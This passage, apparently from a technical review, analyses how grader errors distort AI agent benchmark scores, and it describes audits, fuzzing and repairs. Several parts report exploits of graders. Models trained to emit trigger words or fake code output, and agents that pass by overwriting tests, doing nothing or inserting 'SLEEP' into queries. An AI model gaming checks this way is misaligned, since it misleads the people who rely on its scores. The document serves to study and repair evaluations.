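Let *p* be the agent's true success rate, the share of its artifacts that are correct. The grader passes a share 1 − *r* of these and a share *f* of the remaining 1 − *p*. The score is therefore

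*s* = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

In the invented example from the first section, where *p* is 60%, *r* is 5% and *f* is 40%, the formula gives the score of 73%.

The same formula can be written as *s* = *f* + (1 − *r* − *f*)*p*. An agent that never succeeds scores *f*, one that always succeeds scores 1 − *r*, and each extra point of true success adds only 1 − *r* − *f* points to the score. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of grader errors in training, use an equivalent formula and call this factor *J*, the Youden index. Solving for *p* gives

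*p* = (*s* − *f*) / (1 − *r* − *f*).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The inversion fails when *f* + *r* = 1, because the grader then passes correct and wrong work equally often and the score does not depend on *p*. Near that point, small errors in the score cause large errors in the estimate of *p*. With *f* at 50% and *r* at 30%, an error of 2 points in the score shifts the estimate by 10 points. A score below *f* gives a negative estimate, which means that either chance or a wrong value of *f* has distorted it.

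A more common problem is that researchers take *f* and *r* from other agents or other tasks. To measure them on the agent's own work, someone has to judge a sample of it, and that sample gives a direct estimate of *p* anyway. Borrowed rates can be very inaccurate. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that *f* must be measured on the agent's own mistakes, because a grader can catch random errors well and still miss the ones this agent tends to make.

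Averaging error rates over tasks can also make forecasts inaccurate. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) studied model judges on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where the judges' error rates varied with question difficulty. With 64 attempts per question, a forecast based on average error rates predicted that replacing a single verdict with a majority vote of nine would raise the success rate by 10.0 points, but the actual gain was 4.8 points.

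### The top agent on SWE-bench Verified

Yu and colleagues' strengthened tests cut the top agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%. Suppose those tests are always right and the original tests never failed a correct patch, so *r* = 0. Then *p* is 62.2%, and wrong patches supplied 16.6 points of the original score, or 21% of the accepted patches. The agent had no correct patch for the other 37.8% of tasks, and the original tests wrongly passed it on a fraction *f* = 16.6/37.8, or about 44%, of those.

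The first assumption probably makes *f* too high, since some of the rejected patches are defensible. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examined 2,821 cases from MBPP, a benchmark of simpler tasks, in which a program passed the original tests but failed the extra tests from the extended version. The program was wrong in only 48% of these cases. If half of the top agent's rejected patches were likewise correct, *p* would be 70.5% and *f* about 28%.

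The second assumption makes *f* too low if the original tests failed some correct patches. The calculation then counts those patches as wrong, so the wrong patches that passed appear to be a smaller share of all wrong patches than they are.

### Smaller leads and reversed ranks

When a grader has the same *f* and *r* for two agents, the gap between their scores is (1 − *r* − *f*) times the true gap. Take two agents that truly succeed on 55% and 65% of tasks. With *f* at 44% and *r* at zero, they score 74.8% and 80.4%, so a 10-point lead appears as 5.6 points.

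The agents are still ranked in the right order, but the lead is harder to distinguish from luck. If each agent attempted its own random sample of tasks, a researcher would need about 2.3 times as many tasks to detect the lead with the same confidence. The benchmark also looks closer to being solved than it is, since an agent that solves half the tasks scores 72%.

When *f* differs between agents, their ranking can be wrong. An agent with *p* = 60% and *f* = 40% scores 76%, while a better agent with *p* = 65% and *f* = 20% scores 72%. The weaker agent ranks higher because wrong work that passes adds 16 points to its score and 7 to the other agent's.

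Real data from the five agents that led SWE-bench Verified show this. The table's last column, calculated from Yu and colleagues' scores, again assumes that the new tests' verdicts are correct and that *r* is zero.

| Agent | Original score | Score with new tests | Rank among 30 | Implied *f* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TRAE | 78.8% | 62.2% | 1 → 5 | 44% |
| live-SWE-agent | 77.4% | 65.4% | 2 → 1 | 35% |
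| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 3 → 8 | 40% |
| EPAM AI/Run | 76.8% | 63.8% | 4 → 3 | 36% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 61.8% | 5 → 6 | 38% |

TRAE led live-SWE-agent by 1.4 points on the original tests and trailed it by 3.2 on the new ones. These gaps are 7 and 16 of the 500 tasks, so either could easily have changed with a different set of tasks. Across all 30 agents, the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82, where 1 means an identical order. The original leaderboard was therefore fairly reliable for identifying the agents near the top, but not for identifying the best one.

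### Whether the trend is too steep or too flat

When *r* is zero, the score exceeds the true success rate by (1 − *p*)*f*, the share of all attempts that are wrong but pass. The score rises faster than the true success rate if this share grows from one generation of models to the next, and more slowly if it shrinks. If *f* stays constant, progress therefore looks slower than it is, because better models make fewer wrong attempts and the share shrinks.

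There is good evidence that *f* varies. Iyengar measured how often HumanEval's original tests pass programs that fail the extended ones. The rate was 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o, and it closely tracked accuracy across 17 models. Gupta and Joshi cite a model judge whose *f* rose from 32% to 83% as the model it graded got stronger.

One reason is that better models make subtler mistakes. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that weak models often contradict themselves, which helps a model judge reject their wrong answers, while strong models carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. Another reason may be that strong models fail mainly on problems with awkward special cases, which a short test suite is likely to omit.

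For graders that give a numerical score, part of the rise in false acceptance with larger models comes from where the pass mark is set. Iyengar compared wrong answers from a large and a small Llama model using 19 such graders. At a fixed pass mark, 16 of the graders passed the large model's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar adjusted the pass mark so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did. Test suites have no adjustable pass mark, so this correction can't be applied to them.

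Even a rising *f* does not determine the direction of the error, as two comparisons from earlier sections show. One compares the HumanEval scores of ChatGPT and GPT-4, treating the extended tests as the truth. The other compares security patches by Claude Sonnet 4.0 and Claude Opus 4.7, treating the maintainers' new tests as the truth.

| | ChatGPT to GPT-4, original HumanEval tests | Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, crash check |
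|---|---:|---:|
| Rise in score (points) | 15.2 | 12.5 |
| Rise in true success rate (points) | 12.8 | 16.9 |
| *f* | 27% → 51% | 60% → 75% |
| Wrong passes as a share of all attempts | 9.8% → 12.2% | 33.9% → 29.5% |

In both cases *f* rose, but the HumanEval score overstated the improvement and the crash check understated it. It is unknown whether scores overstate or understate improvement in current coding agents, because METR's comparison with maintainers' decisions covered too few models.

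### Retrying until something passes

Because graders cost little to run, people often improve results by having a model try a task repeatedly and submit the first answer that passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false acceptance limits the gains from this method.

Suppose that for one task *p* = 0.3, *f* = 0.1 and *r* = 0. Each try passes with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and a passing answer is correct with probability 0.3/0.37, or 81%. Iyengar gives the chance of ending up with a correct answer after at most *N* independent tries as

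*S*(*N*) = [*p*(1 − *r*)/*s*] × [1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*].

The first bracket is the chance that an accepted answer is correct, and the second is the chance that at least one answer passes.

| Tries allowed | Some answer passes | The accepted answer exists and is correct |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 37% | 30% |
| 3 | 75% | 61% |
| 10 | 99% | 80% |
| 100 | 100% | 81% |

More tries raise only the second bracket. As they increase, the gap between the reported success rate and the true one grows from 7 points to 19, and the true rate cannot exceed 81%. False rejections do less harm here because, if *f* were zero, they would only make the model try more often.

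Stroebl and colleagues studied false acceptance on HumanEval and MBPP. With each model, they generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used the extended tests to determine which were correct. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. For several weak models, accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so even unlimited tries could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

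The researchers then gave each correct answer a value of 1 and each accepted wrong answer a penalty. When the penalty was 4, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models compared, even though the tries carried no penalty. This is because a model solves the easy tasks in the first few tries, so later tries go to hard ones. At a penalty of 4, accepting an answer raises the expected score only if the answer has more than an 80% chance of being correct. On a hard task with *p* = 0.02 and *f* = 0.1, only 17% of accepted answers are correct.

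Iyengar presents the finding that *f* rises with ability as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but their "false positive rate" is a different quantity, the share of accepted programs that are wrong, and it is higher for weaker models. Suppose a strong model writes 85 correct programs out of 100 and a weak one writes 10. With the values of *f* that Iyengar found for GPT-4o and Vicuna-7B, about 5% of the strong model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's. The strong model's share is lower because it makes far fewer mistakes, even though they are harder to catch.

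Later work shows that a better grader can raise the limit, while more verdicts from similar graders may not. A third of the wrong answers that Iyengar examined on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, were accepted by at least six of eight model judges, and a majority vote of nine verdicts was no real improvement on a single verdict. The input-searching model that Ma and colleagues trained finds new evidence instead of adding similar verdicts, and it improved the choice among contest programs by as much as 10 to 15 percentage points.

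### Training on a grader's mistakes

Developers also use graders to train models. The model attempts each task several times, and training makes it more likely to produce attempts like those that passed. A grader's errors could therefore change the model as well as its score.

If a grader's errors are random, meaning that their likelihood depends only on whether the answer is correct, they mostly slow learning down. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the grader's verdicts on 40% of the training questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when the verdicts were correct. Other models tolerate fewer errors, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the verdicts were reversed.

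A model can learn to produce the features that trigger a grader's systematic errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) used deliberately faulty graders to train models to add and subtract decimals. One grader accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. When the trigger word was "Certainly", the model put it before mostly sound reasoning, and its accuracy levelled off lower than normal. Another grader accepted answers that were close to correct. Its *f* rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps, which left the model little reward to gain by improving.

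Systematic false rejections did much less damage. When the grader rejected correct answers in a particular format, the model stopped using that format and eventually did about as well as usual. Egashira and colleagues also found that training could collapse even when *f* started low.

The faults in real test suites may be milder than these. Zhang trained one copy of a small coding model with MBPP's original tests and another with only the extra tests. The original tests inflated the score during training by 8.4 points. On new tasks, the copy trained with the extra tests scored only 0.2 points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.4 to 0.7. The untrained model already made the mistakes that the original tests rewarded, and training did not make them more common.

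Zhang's main result comes from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for 400 steps, so it is weak evidence about a large agent that can study its grader. But it does show that a grader that accepts defective work can badly distort the score without damaging the model.

### Do benchmark scores overstate capability?

The usual argument that they do has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The grader passes some of the agent's wrong artifacts.
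2. These wrong passes outnumber the correct artifacts that the grader fails.
3. The agent's true success rate on the benchmark is a fair measure of what it can do.
4. The score therefore overstates what the agent can do.

The first premise is well established for coding benchmarks, but the second depends on the agent as well as the grader. It holds when (1 − *p*)*f* > *pr*, or equivalently when *p* < *f*/(*f* + *r*). With *f* at 20% and *r* at 5%, the score is too high for agents with a true success rate below 80% and too low for those above it.

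The top agent's score on SWE-bench Verified is probably too high, but this isn't certain. The agent gained up to 16.6 points from wrong patches that passed the tests and lost 21.2 points on patches that failed them. If it gained the full 16.6 points, the errors would cancel only if more than three-quarters of the failed patches were correct. The tests would have to reject correct patches on about 16.6% of tasks, close to the 16.4% that OpenAI's audit found faulty in the whole benchmark. But if only half of the patches Yu and colleagues judged wrong really were wrong, false rejections worth 8.3 points would be enough.

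In mathematics, the second premise is often false. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote correct answers in equivalent forms, for example by adding a full stop. Four common graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. If *f* were zero and these rates applied to a real benchmark, an agent with a true success rate of 80% would score 43% with the strictest grader and 76% with the most lenient. Actual scores vary less because models seldom write answers in all these forms.

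But mathematics graders also accept wrong answers. One of the four allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted any answer that was off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

An inflated score may not matter to people who only want to know which agent is better. Iyengar found something similar when forecasting which combination of models and attempts would do best on a set of mathematics problems. The largest forecasting error averaged 11.1 points, yet the chosen combination was only about half a point worse than the best, because most of the error was common to all the options. Inflated scores still rank agents correctly when the agents have similar error rates or are far apart in performance, but they don't support a claim about one agent, such as that it resolves 79% of issues.

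The third premise is the easiest to dispute, because most benchmarks give an agent no chance to revise its work. If feedback let the top agent repair half of the wrong patches that were accepted, its success rate would rise from 62.2% to 70.5%. Feedback could also help it fix the patches that failed, which might raise its success rate above its original score.

However, someone has to notice a defect before the agent can fix it, and a pass suggests there is nothing to look for. The argument is therefore strong about what coding agents get right unaided, but much weaker about what they could do with a careful reviewer.

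### Capability thresholds in safety evaluations

AI companies use some evaluations to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stricter safeguards. Suppose a company sets the threshold at a 50% success rate on a set of hacking tasks. If *r* is 30% and *f* is zero, a model that truly succeeds 60% of the time scores 42% and appears below the threshold. If *f* is 30% and *r* is zero, a model that truly succeeds 40% of the time scores 58% and appears above it.

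The first error could lead the company to release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs. The second leads to unnecessary safeguards, which cost money and restrict legitimate users. False rejections are therefore usually the more serious error when testing whether a model is dangerous, while false acceptances are more serious when testing whether people can rely on a model, for example to repair security bugs.

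An evaluator who knows the error rates only roughly can still calculate a range for *p*, the share of tasks the model actually solved. Suppose the score is 42%, the false rejection rate *r* is between zero and 30%, and the false acceptance rate *f* is between zero and 10%. The highest *r* and lowest *f* give a *p* of 60%, and the lowest *r* and highest *f* give 36%. The evaluator should use the 60% when trying to rule out a dangerous ability and the 36% when claiming that the model is reliable.

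Retrying widens the difference between the two uses. An attacker can often see whether a break-in worked, which is as good as having a nearly perfect grader. With a 30% chance of success on each independent try, ten tries give a 97% chance of at least one success, so a score based on one attempt greatly understates the danger if failed attempts have few consequences for the attacker. A defender with the same success rate who relies on tests with an *f* of 10% will succeed at most 81% of the time, no matter how many tries are allowed.

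## How to find and repair a grader that accepts wrong work

Calculating the true success rate from a score requires both *f* and *r*. An auditor can estimate both by running the grader on artifacts already known to be correct or incorrect. The grader's wrong verdicts also show which tasks need repair.

### Testing a grader with known artifacts

Zhang and colleagues tested the graders of seven benchmarks in this way for *Veritas*. They usually started from a task's reference solution and changed it slightly, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes not. Suppose the task is to repair the `median` function that forgets to sort, for lists of odd length. The artifacts could be these:

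| Artifact | Example | Right verdict | What the opposite verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Return `sorted(xs)[len(xs) // 2]` | Pass | The tests or their environment are broken |
| Harmless variant | The same, with the sorting written out by hand | Pass | The tests demand one implementation |
| No-op | Leave the faulty function as it was | Fail | The tests do not check the task |
| Near-miss | Sort the list, but divide its length by 3 | Fail | The tests try too few inputs |

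The full audit has five steps:

1. Run the grader on the reference. If the reference fails, drop the task, because the fault may lie in the auditor's own setup.
2. Confirm that some artifacts pass and others fail. A grader that gives every artifact the same verdict is useless.
3. Delete one of the grader's checks and run the artifacts again. At least one verdict should change. If none does, the artifacts could not have shown whether that check worked.
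4. Have a person examine every artifact that got an unexpected verdict and decide whether the artifact or the grader is at fault.
5. Repeat everything three times and drop tasks whose verdicts change.

The third step applies mutation testing to the grader to measure how good the audit is. Zhang and colleagues used all five steps on SWE-bench Verified and τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. They used only steps 1, 2 and 4 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, and on TB-Science.

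### What the audit found

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Tasks with a fault | Fault |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| τ²-bench | 146 | 57 | Passes a near-miss, or cannot tell a no-op from success by comparing databases |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 | Gives full marks to the reference patch with one block removed |
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 | Passes a wrong artifact or fails a correct one |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 | Passes defective output |
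| TB-Science | 39 | 3 | Passes defective output |

On 33 of the 57 faulty τ²-bench tasks, the grader rejected the no-op but caught only 53% of the near-misses on average, so an agent that skipped one required step had about an even chance of passing. The other 24 are airline tasks in which the right outcome is to leave the database unchanged. On 23 of them, the grader checks only that the database is unchanged, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks. The original τ-bench had the same weakness. The grader did not reject a harmless variant on any τ²-bench task.

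The Terminal-Bench and TB-Science rows cover only part of each benchmark. Only 33 of 66 Terminal-Bench tasks were usable, because the reference solution failed the task's own tests on 22 and got no verdict on 10, and one environment did not build. The six faulty Terminal-Bench tasks are therefore 18% of the 33 tested, not 9%, which would be their share of all 66. TB-Science had 39 usable tasks out of 70.

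For Terminal-Bench and TB-Science, the researchers stopped the reference script early, removed its last working line, or damaged one of its output files, for example by multiplying a number by 1.1, deleting a record or reversing a comparison in a program. The Terminal-Bench tests accepted 44 of 133 altered results, and the TB-Science tests accepted 46 of 146. The researchers examined the accepted results by hand and found that only 10 on Terminal-Bench and 5 on TB-Science were defective. Most of the accepted alterations had done no harm, such as removing a line that only printed a message, so the acceptance rate of about a third overstates the share of errors that the tests miss.

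If the tests were right to reject all the others, *f* for this kind of damage is 10 out of 99 (about 10%) on Terminal-Bench and 5 out of 105 (about 5%) on TB-Science. Skipping step 4 would have made the graders look several times worse than they are.

In an audit of *Agents' Last Exam*, one model read about 43,000 lines of grading code and reported 723 suspected faults. A second model tried to refute each report and rejected any it had doubts about, which left 158. The researchers then ran test submissions for 70 of these, which confirmed 36 faults and refuted 2. Another 31 tests were inconclusive because the reference did not get full marks, and one did not run. The confirmed faults affect 27 tasks. Adding the untested faults that survived refutation would raise this to 62 of 82 tasks. Since 36 of the 38 conclusive tests confirmed the fault, the true number of affected tasks is probably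 higher than 27.

A clean audit result can also mislead, because the grader may still accept wrong patches. On 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks with stable verdicts, the grader rejected every empty patch and every reference patch with a line removed. Yet the stronger tests in SWE-ABS rejected previously passing patches on half of the benchmark's tasks. Removing a line from the developers' fix tends to break behaviour they tested, but an agent's own fix can go wrong in cases they never considered. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat passing the audit as necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy grader.

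### Does removing a block always break a patch?

DeepSWE is a set of long programming tasks with handwritten tests meant to accept any working implementation. Zhang and colleagues call its graders the strongest they examined. They removed one block of changed lines at a time from each reference patch. On 36 of 106 tasks, the grader still gave full marks to at least one of the resulting patches.

A patch made by removing part of the reference patch can still be a correct solution, even if it is described as incomplete by construction. Suppose the reference patch for a `median` function has three blocks. One sorts the list, one averages the two middle entries when the length is even, and one rewrites the function's description. Removing either of the first two blocks breaks the function, but removing the third doesn't change its behavior, so a grader should accept the result.

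Removing part of a solution doesn't always make it wrong, so a grader that still gives full marks may not be defective. When the researchers removed single lines, the grader gave full marks on 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of them the missing line was a comment or documentation. They therefore reported only the result for blocks. Removing a block can also be harmless if it consists of documentation or of a safeguard that duplicates another one. On Terminal-Bench and TB-Science, most of the altered results that passed turned out to be harmless.

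The 36 is therefore an upper limit on the number of faulty tasks that this test exposed, but more graders could be weak, because removing blocks produces only errors of omission. A task with many blocks also has more chances to fail the audit than a task with two, so the 34% rate is not comparable with the rates for other benchmarks.

### ReviveBench's three checks

An audit that starts from the reference cannot easily show that the reference is wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* recommends three checks that use other evidence.

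The first check is to solve each test case by the method the specification prescribes and compare the error with the grader's limit. Running the reference solution through the grader does not show whether the limit is reachable, because the reference and the grader may share the same assumptions. If the prescribed method is accurate to 1% and the grader allows 0.1%, every agent that follows instructions will fail. This check found the four unreachable accuracy limits in ReviveBench, and the researchers deleted one case. It cannot find limits that are too loose, because a correct method meets them easily.

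The second check is to investigate cases where independent solutions agree with each other but not with the reference. In the industrial-controller task, three models produced identical logs that ran one step ahead of the reference. The models were right, because the reference contradicted a worked example in the specification. The benchmark's developers had used the reference program to generate the expected answers, so comparing the program with those answers could not have revealed the error. They now recommend working out some test answers by hand.

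Agreement does not prove that the reference is wrong. In another task, four programs agreed on an area that differed from the reference, but the reference was right. The shape's outline crossed itself, and the program that generated the reference had repaired the outline before measuring it, while the grading code had not. For a bow-tie outline, the usual area formula subtracts one loop's area from the other's, while repairing the outline first gives their sum. Models can also share a mistake, so agreement is a reason to look for a fault but does not show where it is.

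The third check recomputes every diagnostic from the artifact instead of using the figure the agent reported. It is the only one of the three aimed at false acceptance. It would catch an invented measurement, but it would miss correct numbers obtained by the wrong method, as in the fluid task.

### A checklist and a do-nothing agent

Some faults are easy to find before anyone builds near-misses. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (Zhu et al., 2025) lists questions about a benchmark's tasks, grading and reporting. These include whether agents can access the answers, whether one task leaves data behind for the next, and whether an agent could pass by guessing.

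Agents that are too simple to succeed can expose a faulty grader, as did the one that passed τ-bench tasks with empty responses. An agent that recited the whole database passed 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail ones, because the grader only searched the reply for certain text. Such agents cost almost nothing to run, and any points they earn reveal a fault, but they cannot reveal a grader that fails only on subtler errors.

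Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had faults in their grading, seven had faults in their tasks, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the tests without the password, replace them with one that always passes, and score 100%. KernelBench, which grades programs for graphics processors, tested them on random numbers but never varied the shape or memory layout of the data, which overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. By contrast, changes to websites since OSWorld's release broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its web-browser section and lowered one agent's score there by 28 points.

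The team also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, in which agents attack web applications. In one type of attack, the agent tells a database to pause if a guess is correct and learns the answer from the delay. The grader looked for the command `SLEEP` in the database log, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. This fault inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

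A checklist records whether developers followed a practice, not whether it worked. For example, SWE-bench Verified satisfies the item on having people review the tests, but its tests still pass wrong patches.

### Using a model as the auditor

Reviewing every task by hand is slow, so *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent instead. The system, Auto Benchmark Audit, first collects a task's instruction, environment, reference and tests. Claude Opus 4.7 then looks for faults and cites the file that supports each finding. In a second mode, it also reads the records of earlier agent runs.

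The team audited 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and the auditor reported a major fault in 25.7% of them. The rate was 14.1% for coding tasks and 25.7% for science tasks. A major fault here means one that makes the task unsolvable, and the total includes unclear instructions and missing software as well as bad tests, so these percentages do not estimate how often graders accept wrong work.

The system fully identified 14 of the 21 faults for which the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had separately prepared repairs, and partly identified another 3. When the researchers reviewed 56 major findings from 12 prominent benchmarks, they judged 73% fully correct and 91% at least partly correct. The findings are reliable enough to show developers where to look first, but not to justify deleting a task without a human check.

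With only the files to read, the auditor found about half of the major faults that it reported when it also had access to agents' runs. This comparison covers the benchmarks that it audited both ways.

Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Scores would rise if the auditor mostly finds faults that make correct work fail, but they would also rise if it flagged hard but sound tasks. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues report a statistical test against the idea that agents' failures drove the extra findings. Either way, higher scores do not show that the remaining tests reject wrong work.

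### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to find ones that it handles badly. For a grader, the inputs are wrong answers. Ray (*Before the Model Learns the Bug*, 2026) generated such answers for arithmetic problems, requests to software tools and short programs, then ran each one through a deliberately faulty grader and a stricter one. Any answer that only the faulty grader accepts points to a missing check.

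The method also shows how much each repair helps. The faulty arithmetic grader accepted an answer if its first number was right. Ray then added checks one at a time.

| Check added to the arithmetic grader | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---:|
| None | 100 of 120 |
| The final answer must be marked | 28 of 120 |
| Contradictory final answers fail | 28 of 120 |
| Numbers must match closely | 0 of 120 |

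The second repair made no difference to these answers because the first had already dealt with the contradictions. For short programs, the largest gains came from rejecting printed text in place of a returned value and from adding hidden tests.

The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ray planted the faults, chose the kinds of wrong answer and wrote the strict grader to handle them. A fuzzer finds only the kinds of error it can generate, and real graders may fail on other kinds.

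Ray's trial of existing graders is more informative. Math-Verify, a widely used checker of mathematical answers, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, while a checker built on SymPy accepted none. In all ten, the response contained the right number but did not present it as a final answer, so whether they were wrong depends on how strict the instructions were. The SymPy checker could read fewer answer formats, which Ray presents as a trade-off, but in this sample both checkers accepted all 40 correct answers.

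A third tool rejected all 80 wrong tool requests it received because it could not read any of them. The sample contained no correct requests, which might have revealed the problem. An *f* of zero is meaningless if the grader would have rejected correct requests too.

### Writing the task and the grader from one specification

Many faults arise because different people, or the same person at different times, write the instruction, the environment, the reference and the tests. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) generates all four from one specification.

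This method produced 300 tasks in Odoo, a program that companies use to manage orders, stock and manufacturing. In a typical task, the agent has to meet customers' orders on time at the lowest cost. An expert describes the rules, and an engineer writes them as a mathematical optimization problem. A solver finds the best possible result or reports that none exists. Other programs then turn the same problem into the instruction, the starting database, the reference solution and the grader.

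The grader accepts any final state that obeys the rules and matches the lowest cost. If two suppliers offer the same price and delivery time, the agent may choose either, even though the reference uses only one. An agent that breaks any rule gets no credit for keeping costs low, which avoids the problem with partial credit described earlier.

Rana and Ivanov confirmed that on all 300 tasks, a submission that does nothing scored zero and the reference solution got full marks. They also checked 16,159 runs for any that obeyed every rule and still beat the solver's best result, which would reveal a fault in the grader or the mathematics, and found none. If they find a fault, they can correct the generator once and recreate every affected task.

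These checks would all miss a rule that the expert forgot. Suppose a company never buys a critical part from a single supplier, but the specification omits this rule. The solver's cheapest plan might use one supplier. The instruction, reference and grader would be consistent, and no agent could beat the solver's cost, but an experienced buyer would reject the plan. If an agent sensibly used two suppliers at a higher cost, the grader would mark it down. Near-misses built from the specification would not help, because they would not test the missing rule.

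The method also requires tasks that can be described as optimization problems, so it suits purchasing better than a literature review or a negotiation. But experts needed only about 40 hours to produce the 29 patterns of work from which the generator made all 300 tasks.

### What tightening costs

Developers who find a grader too lenient usually add checks, but each new check can also reject correct work. On 53 tasks, for example, SWE-ABS's new tests required details of the reference patch.

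Graders written by models often reject correct work. In *Veritas*, Zhang and colleagues audited existing graders and also had coding agents write new graders from the task alone, without seeing the reference solution or any submission. On Terminal-Bench, the new graders rejected 97% of no-ops and 89% of the damaged results that the official tests reject, but they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. These figures count a missing verdict as an error, and 7 of the 189 artifacts had no verdict. Even if all seven were reference solutions, the graders explicitly rejected about a third of the reference solutions.

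In one airline task, a customer with silver membership books a basic-economy ticket and asks to use her full free baggage allowance. The airline's policy gives silver members one free bag, but Claude Code assumed that basic economy includes none and wrote a grader that required zero bags. The grader therefore rejected a correct booking. With access to Veritas's library of rules and its advice on writing graders, Claude Code found that the allowance depends on membership and wrote a new grader that accepted the booking.

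More information did not help unless the agent also had guidance on how strict to be. Veritas includes nine short instructions, for example that each check should be as loose as possible while still separating correct work from incorrect work. Without these instructions, the agent wrote more checks and rejected more correct work. Its agreement with the official verdicts on τ²-bench fell from 0.79 to 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

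*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same bias in tests for short programs. Language models were asked to judge whether programs were correct and to write test suites for the same tasks. The models were fairly good judges, but their suites accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, mainly because the models invented requirements that weren't in the task. The models wrote each suite in one go, without reasoning first. Letting them reason narrowed the gap between judging and writing tests for Claude Opus but not for GPT-5.1, so the percentages may not hold for every current model.

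The researchers then discarded every suite that failed a program known to be correct. The false rejection rate fell from 58–92% to 5% or less, but only 5–39% of the suites remained. Selecting on false rejections alone also favours suites that check very little, since an empty suite never rejects a correct program. For the weakest model, 43% of the remaining suites were vacuous.

Repairing the suites worked better than discarding them. Chen and colleagues kept each test's input, ran a reference program on it and replaced any wrong expected answer with the program's output. This produced 3.3 to 10.6 times as many usable suites. The repaired suites rejected at most 6% of correct programs and caught at least 94% of wrong ones. The models had chosen good inputs but miscalculated the answers. As with EvalPlus, the tests require programs to reproduce any error in the reference program's output.

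### Why one error rate is not enough

An audit that reported only *f* would rank graders misleadingly. The graders that *Veritas* wrote for Terminal-Bench have an *f* of about 11% on damaged results and an *r* of about 55% on references. On *f* alone, they would rank above a lenient grader with an *f* of 44%, the estimate for the top agent on SWE-bench Verified, and an *r* of zero.

| | Strict grader | Lenient grader |
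|---|---:|---:|
| False acceptance rate, *f* | 11% | 44% |
| False rejection rate, *r* | 55% | 0% |
| Score of an agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks | 31% | 78% |
| Score of an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks | 35% | 83% |

The strict grader's *f* is a quarter of the lenient grader's, but both its scores are further from the true values. It also shrinks a true 10-point lead between the two agents to 3.4 points, compared with 5.6 under the lenient grader, so it is worse for ranking agents. Someone deciding whether to install a security patch might still prefer the strict grader, because about 86% of the first agent's accepted work would be correct, compared with 77% under the lenient one.

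It is therefore safest to collect correct and wrong artifacts first, then add or loosen checks, and then measure both rates on artifacts that did not guide the repair. The correct artifacts should include solutions unlike the reference, because *r* can look low only because the test set resembles the solution the grader's author had in mind. When Chen and colleagues tried correct programs from other model families, the false rejection rate of the suites that survived their filter rose from 1.0% to 6.4%.

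### Correcting and reporting the scores

After a grader is repaired, old scores are no longer comparable with new ones. ReviveBench regrades the saved submissions if the repair leaves the specification unchanged, but reruns the agents if the repair adds information to the specification, because the earlier runs lacked that information. Regrading requires saved submissions, and a record of each agent's actions helps developers investigate disputed verdicts.

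For eight of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, the developers did not acknowledge faults in the design or implementation. None of the ten met every reporting item on the team's checklist, which asks developers to estimate how much known faults change the scores, give the statistical uncertainty, and publish the results of trivial agents alongside those of real ones. These disclosures let readers judge whether a lead of one or two points could be an error, though they do not make the grader more accurate.

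A published error rate also needs its denominator and a description of the artifacts it was measured on. For Terminal-Bench, a useful entry would state that the tests accepted 10 of 99 defective results on 33 of the 66 tasks, and that the auditors made those results by damaging reference solutions. It would also state that *r* is unknown. The tests accepted all 33 reference solutions only because the auditors had dropped every task whose reference failed, and nobody checked whether any of the 89 altered results that the tests rejected were still correct.
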